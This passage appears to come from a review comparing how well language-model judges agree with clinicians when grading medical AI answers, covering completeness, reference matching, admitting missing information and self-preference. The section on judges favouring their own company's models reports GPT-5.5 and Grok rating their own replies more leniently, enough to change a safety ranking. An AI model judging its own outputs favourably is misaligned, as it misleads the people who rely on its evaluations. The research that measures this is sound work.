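The judge agreed with each doctor better than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy. It agreed with them less well on completeness, even though scoring completeness didn't require subtle clinical judgment. An answer got full marks if it addressed every medical question the user had explicitly asked, which is easier to check than whether a rationale has all the premises it needs.

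The judge's agreement with the specialist on accuracy may be slightly inflated. The specialist had also prepared the reference answers that the judge used, so its ratings partly reflected the specialist's own opinions. The resident's ratings are a better check, and the judge's kappa with the resident was almost as high.

### Answers to questions about patient records

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, reports much higher agreement. Models answered clinicians' questions about patient records, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer substantially agreed with a clinician's reference answer. Three physicians independently reviewed 79 of these judgments. GPT-4o-mini matched their majority verdict 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.911.

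The judge also classified wrong answers. It matched the physicians on 89% of reasoning errors, 83% of omissions and 73% of hallucinations (invented or false statements). An "omission" here meant that the model had refused, given no answer or written something irrelevant, so the 83% doesn't show that the judge can find a missing premise in a rationale.

In a separate check, two physicians reviewed 100 answers. One accepted an answer if its core matched the reference, while the other required complete agreement in substance. The lenient physician accepted 26 answers, the strict one accepted 13 and the judge accepted 14. The judge disagreed with the strict physician on one answer, for a kappa of 0.957, but its kappa with the lenient physician was only 0.572. The physicians had a kappa of 0.559 with each other.

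One answer gave a patient only one of the five cancer screening recommendations in the reference. The lenient physician gave it credit and the strict one didn't. They agreed about what the answer said, as the Thai bar examiners seem to have done, but disagreed about how much an answer has to include. Basu had decided in advance that the strict standard was the relevant one, so treating 0.957 as the main result was reasonable. The 0.572 is more relevant to a hospital that would accept partial answers.

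### Answers that should admit missing information

Another proxy for judging sufficiency is noticing when an answer is too confident for the information available. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, replied to the shortened conversations. A good reply would mention that information was missing, ask for it or qualify the advice. Models from the same four companies judged whether each reply had done so.

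Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, rated 50 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model had written each one. The table shows the share that each rater considered appropriate:

| Rater | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
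| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, and Grok was slightly stricter. Kappa was 0.47 between the two clinicians and ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 between judges and clinicians.

Some of the shortened messages were poor tests. Afrasyab checked the 33 distinct messages behind the sample and found that 14 could still be answered and seven asked for tasks, such as rewriting a text, that don't call for admitting uncertainty. But these flaws don't explain the judges' leniency. The gap between the judges' average and the human majority was larger on the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost important information, at 29 percentage points instead of 21.

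Requiring all four judges to approve a reply helped only a little. This rule gave a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter clinician, almost the same as using Grok alone. All four judges approved the same 31 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of these and the lenient one rejected five. The sample is too small to say which rule is best.

Afrasyab's study of evidence-sufficiency prompting asked a similar question and found the opposite. The judge flagged 44% of responses as unsafe, while the majority of three clinicians flagged only 6.7%. Depending on which study we relied on, we might conclude that model judges are too lenient with overconfident medical answers or far too strict.

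### Judges that favour their own company's models

When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies to the shortened conversations, it approved 86% of them. The judges from the other three companies approved an average of 70%. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 16-point difference to favouritism, because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Afrasyab corrects for this by subtracting the judge's general leniency:

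same-company preference = (own judge − other judges, on the company's model) − (own judge − other judges, on the other models)

GPT-5.5 approved about 83% of replies from other companies' models, while the judges it was compared with approved 78%. It was therefore about five points more lenient in general, and subtracting that leaves an 11-point preference for its own replies. The correction can also reveal a preference that does not show up in the raw figures. Grok's approval rate for its own replies was five points lower than the other judges' rate, but it was strict with every model, and after the correction it favoured its own replies by four points.

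Across all four companies, the preference was only just statistically significant. Of the 24 ways to match four judges to four models, the real matching produced the strongest effect. This gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest this test can give. The study also had only one judge from each company, and that judge was the same model as the one being judged, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 favours OpenAI's models in general or just its own way of writing.

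Even a judge's moderate preference for its own replies can change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it marked 14% of its own replies as overconfident, which made them the second safest of the four models' replies. When only the other three companies' judges scored them, they marked 30% as overconfident, and GPT-5.5 fell to third.

Ajmal M. and colleagues also report that judges favoured their own outputs, by 0.096 points out of 1 for HuatuoGPT and 0.051 for GPT-4o-mini. But they compared each model's score for itself with the average score from other judges, without correcting for each judge's overall leniency. HuatuoGPT approved every failure it scored, so its apparent self-preference may only reflect general leniency.

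Giving the judge a reference answer may leave less room for favouritism. Basu used an OpenAI judge to score GPT-4o's answers about patient records, then rescored them with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two judges disagreed on 11% of the 301 answers, but neither was consistently more lenient. The published figures imply that the OpenAI judge accepted 79 answers and the Claude judge 78. This is only one pair of judges, but the comparison shows no sign that the OpenAI judge was biased towards OpenAI's model.

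### Why the agreement figures differ

| Study | What people and judges assessed | Reference in the prompt | Judges with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmal M. and colleagues | Reasoning that clinicians had failed | Correct diagnosis | Approved 48% to 100% of failures | Intraclass correlation 0.80 |
| Bulla and colleagues | Completeness | Written answer | Kappa 0.44 and 0.47 | Kappa 0.57 |
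| Bulla and colleagues | Accuracy | Written answer | Kappa 0.79 and 0.75 | Kappa 0.66 |
| Basu | Match with a reference | Written answer | Kappa 0.57 and 0.96 | Kappa 0.56 |
| Afrasyab | Openness about missing information | None | Kappa 0.26 to 0.55 | Kappa 0.47 |

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing rows explains little. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the judge, the texts or the clinicians stay the same.

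A reference answer seems to help a judge mainly when it contains enough information to decide the score. GPT-4o-mini had the correct diagnosis in its prompt both when it scored the diagnosis and when it scored the handling of alternatives, but it approved 15.5% of failures on diagnosis and 97% of failures on alternatives. The correct diagnosis is enough to tell whether another diagnosis is wrong, but not whether the reasons given are sufficient. High agreement on matching answers to a reference is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess a rationale.

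The empathy ratings in the ophthalmology study complicate this explanation. The judge agreed with the specialist as well on empathy as on accuracy, although a reference answer does little to help it decide whether a reply acknowledges a patient's worry. But a judge can identify a sentence that acknowledges the worry, whereas it has no such sentence to identify when a question goes unanswered or a clinical note omits something.

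Clear instructions aren't enough to produce agreement either. The judges in the study by Ajmal M. and colleagues used the clinicians' own scoring guide and still approved about half or more of the failures. A list of what a particular answer should contain may be more useful than a general guide. DeLucia and colleagues found that judges had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 on a dataset where clinicians had written a list for each question, but about 0.50, no better than guessing, on another dataset where models had written the lists.

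That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the clinicians' lists, because GPT-4.1 labelled the first dataset by applying the same lists. The high AUCs show that models apply a given list in much the same way, but not that they share a clinician's overall opinion. The low AUCs are more informative, since clinicians labelled the omissions in the second dataset themselves. They suggest that a checklist is of little use if the judge can't identify what belongs on it. Model-written lists did help Fox and colleagues' judges find omissions in clinical notes, but those judges could draw up their lists from a transcript.

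Kappa also depends on how common the failures are, but this can't explain the low agreement on completeness in the ophthalmology study. The judge and the specialist agreed on 89.5% of accuracy ratings and 73.3% of completeness ratings. Together with the kappas, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 50% for accuracy and 53% for completeness. Because the chance levels are so close, the difference in kappa must come almost entirely from the judge and the specialist disagreeing more often about completeness.

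In Afrasyab's study of evidence-sufficiency prompting, by contrast, the rarity of failures sharply limits kappa. If a judge flags 44% of responses and clinicians flag 6.7%, kappa can't exceed 0.17, even if the judge flags every response that the clinicians flagged.

The choice of clinicians can matter more than the choice of judge. In Basu's study, the same judge's kappa was 0.57 with one physician and 0.96 with another. In Afrasyab's study, the two clinicians' approval rates were 18 points apart, as large as the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge and larger than GPT-5.5's 11-point preference for its own replies.

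Taking the majority verdict of several clinicians can change the standard again. If three clinicians each independently flag 15% of responses as unsafe, at least two of them will flag the same response only about 6% of the time. The majority verdict can therefore look very lenient even if none of the clinicians is. If they mostly flag the same responses, taking a majority makes little difference. A study should therefore report each clinician's rate as well as the majority's.

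This may be part of why Afrasyab's two studies point in opposite directions. In the study of shortened conversations, the judges rated 16% to 34% of replies as too confident, and the independent clinicians rated 30% and 48% that way. In the other study, the judge rated 44% as too confident, but a majority of clinicians did so for only 6.7%. The human standard, or the quality of the responses, therefore changed more than the judge's strictness did. Prompting models to check their evidence should also make overconfident answers rarer, which would lower the clinicians' figure without making the clinicians more lenient. To separate these causes, the same clinicians and judges would have to rate both sets of responses under the same instructions.
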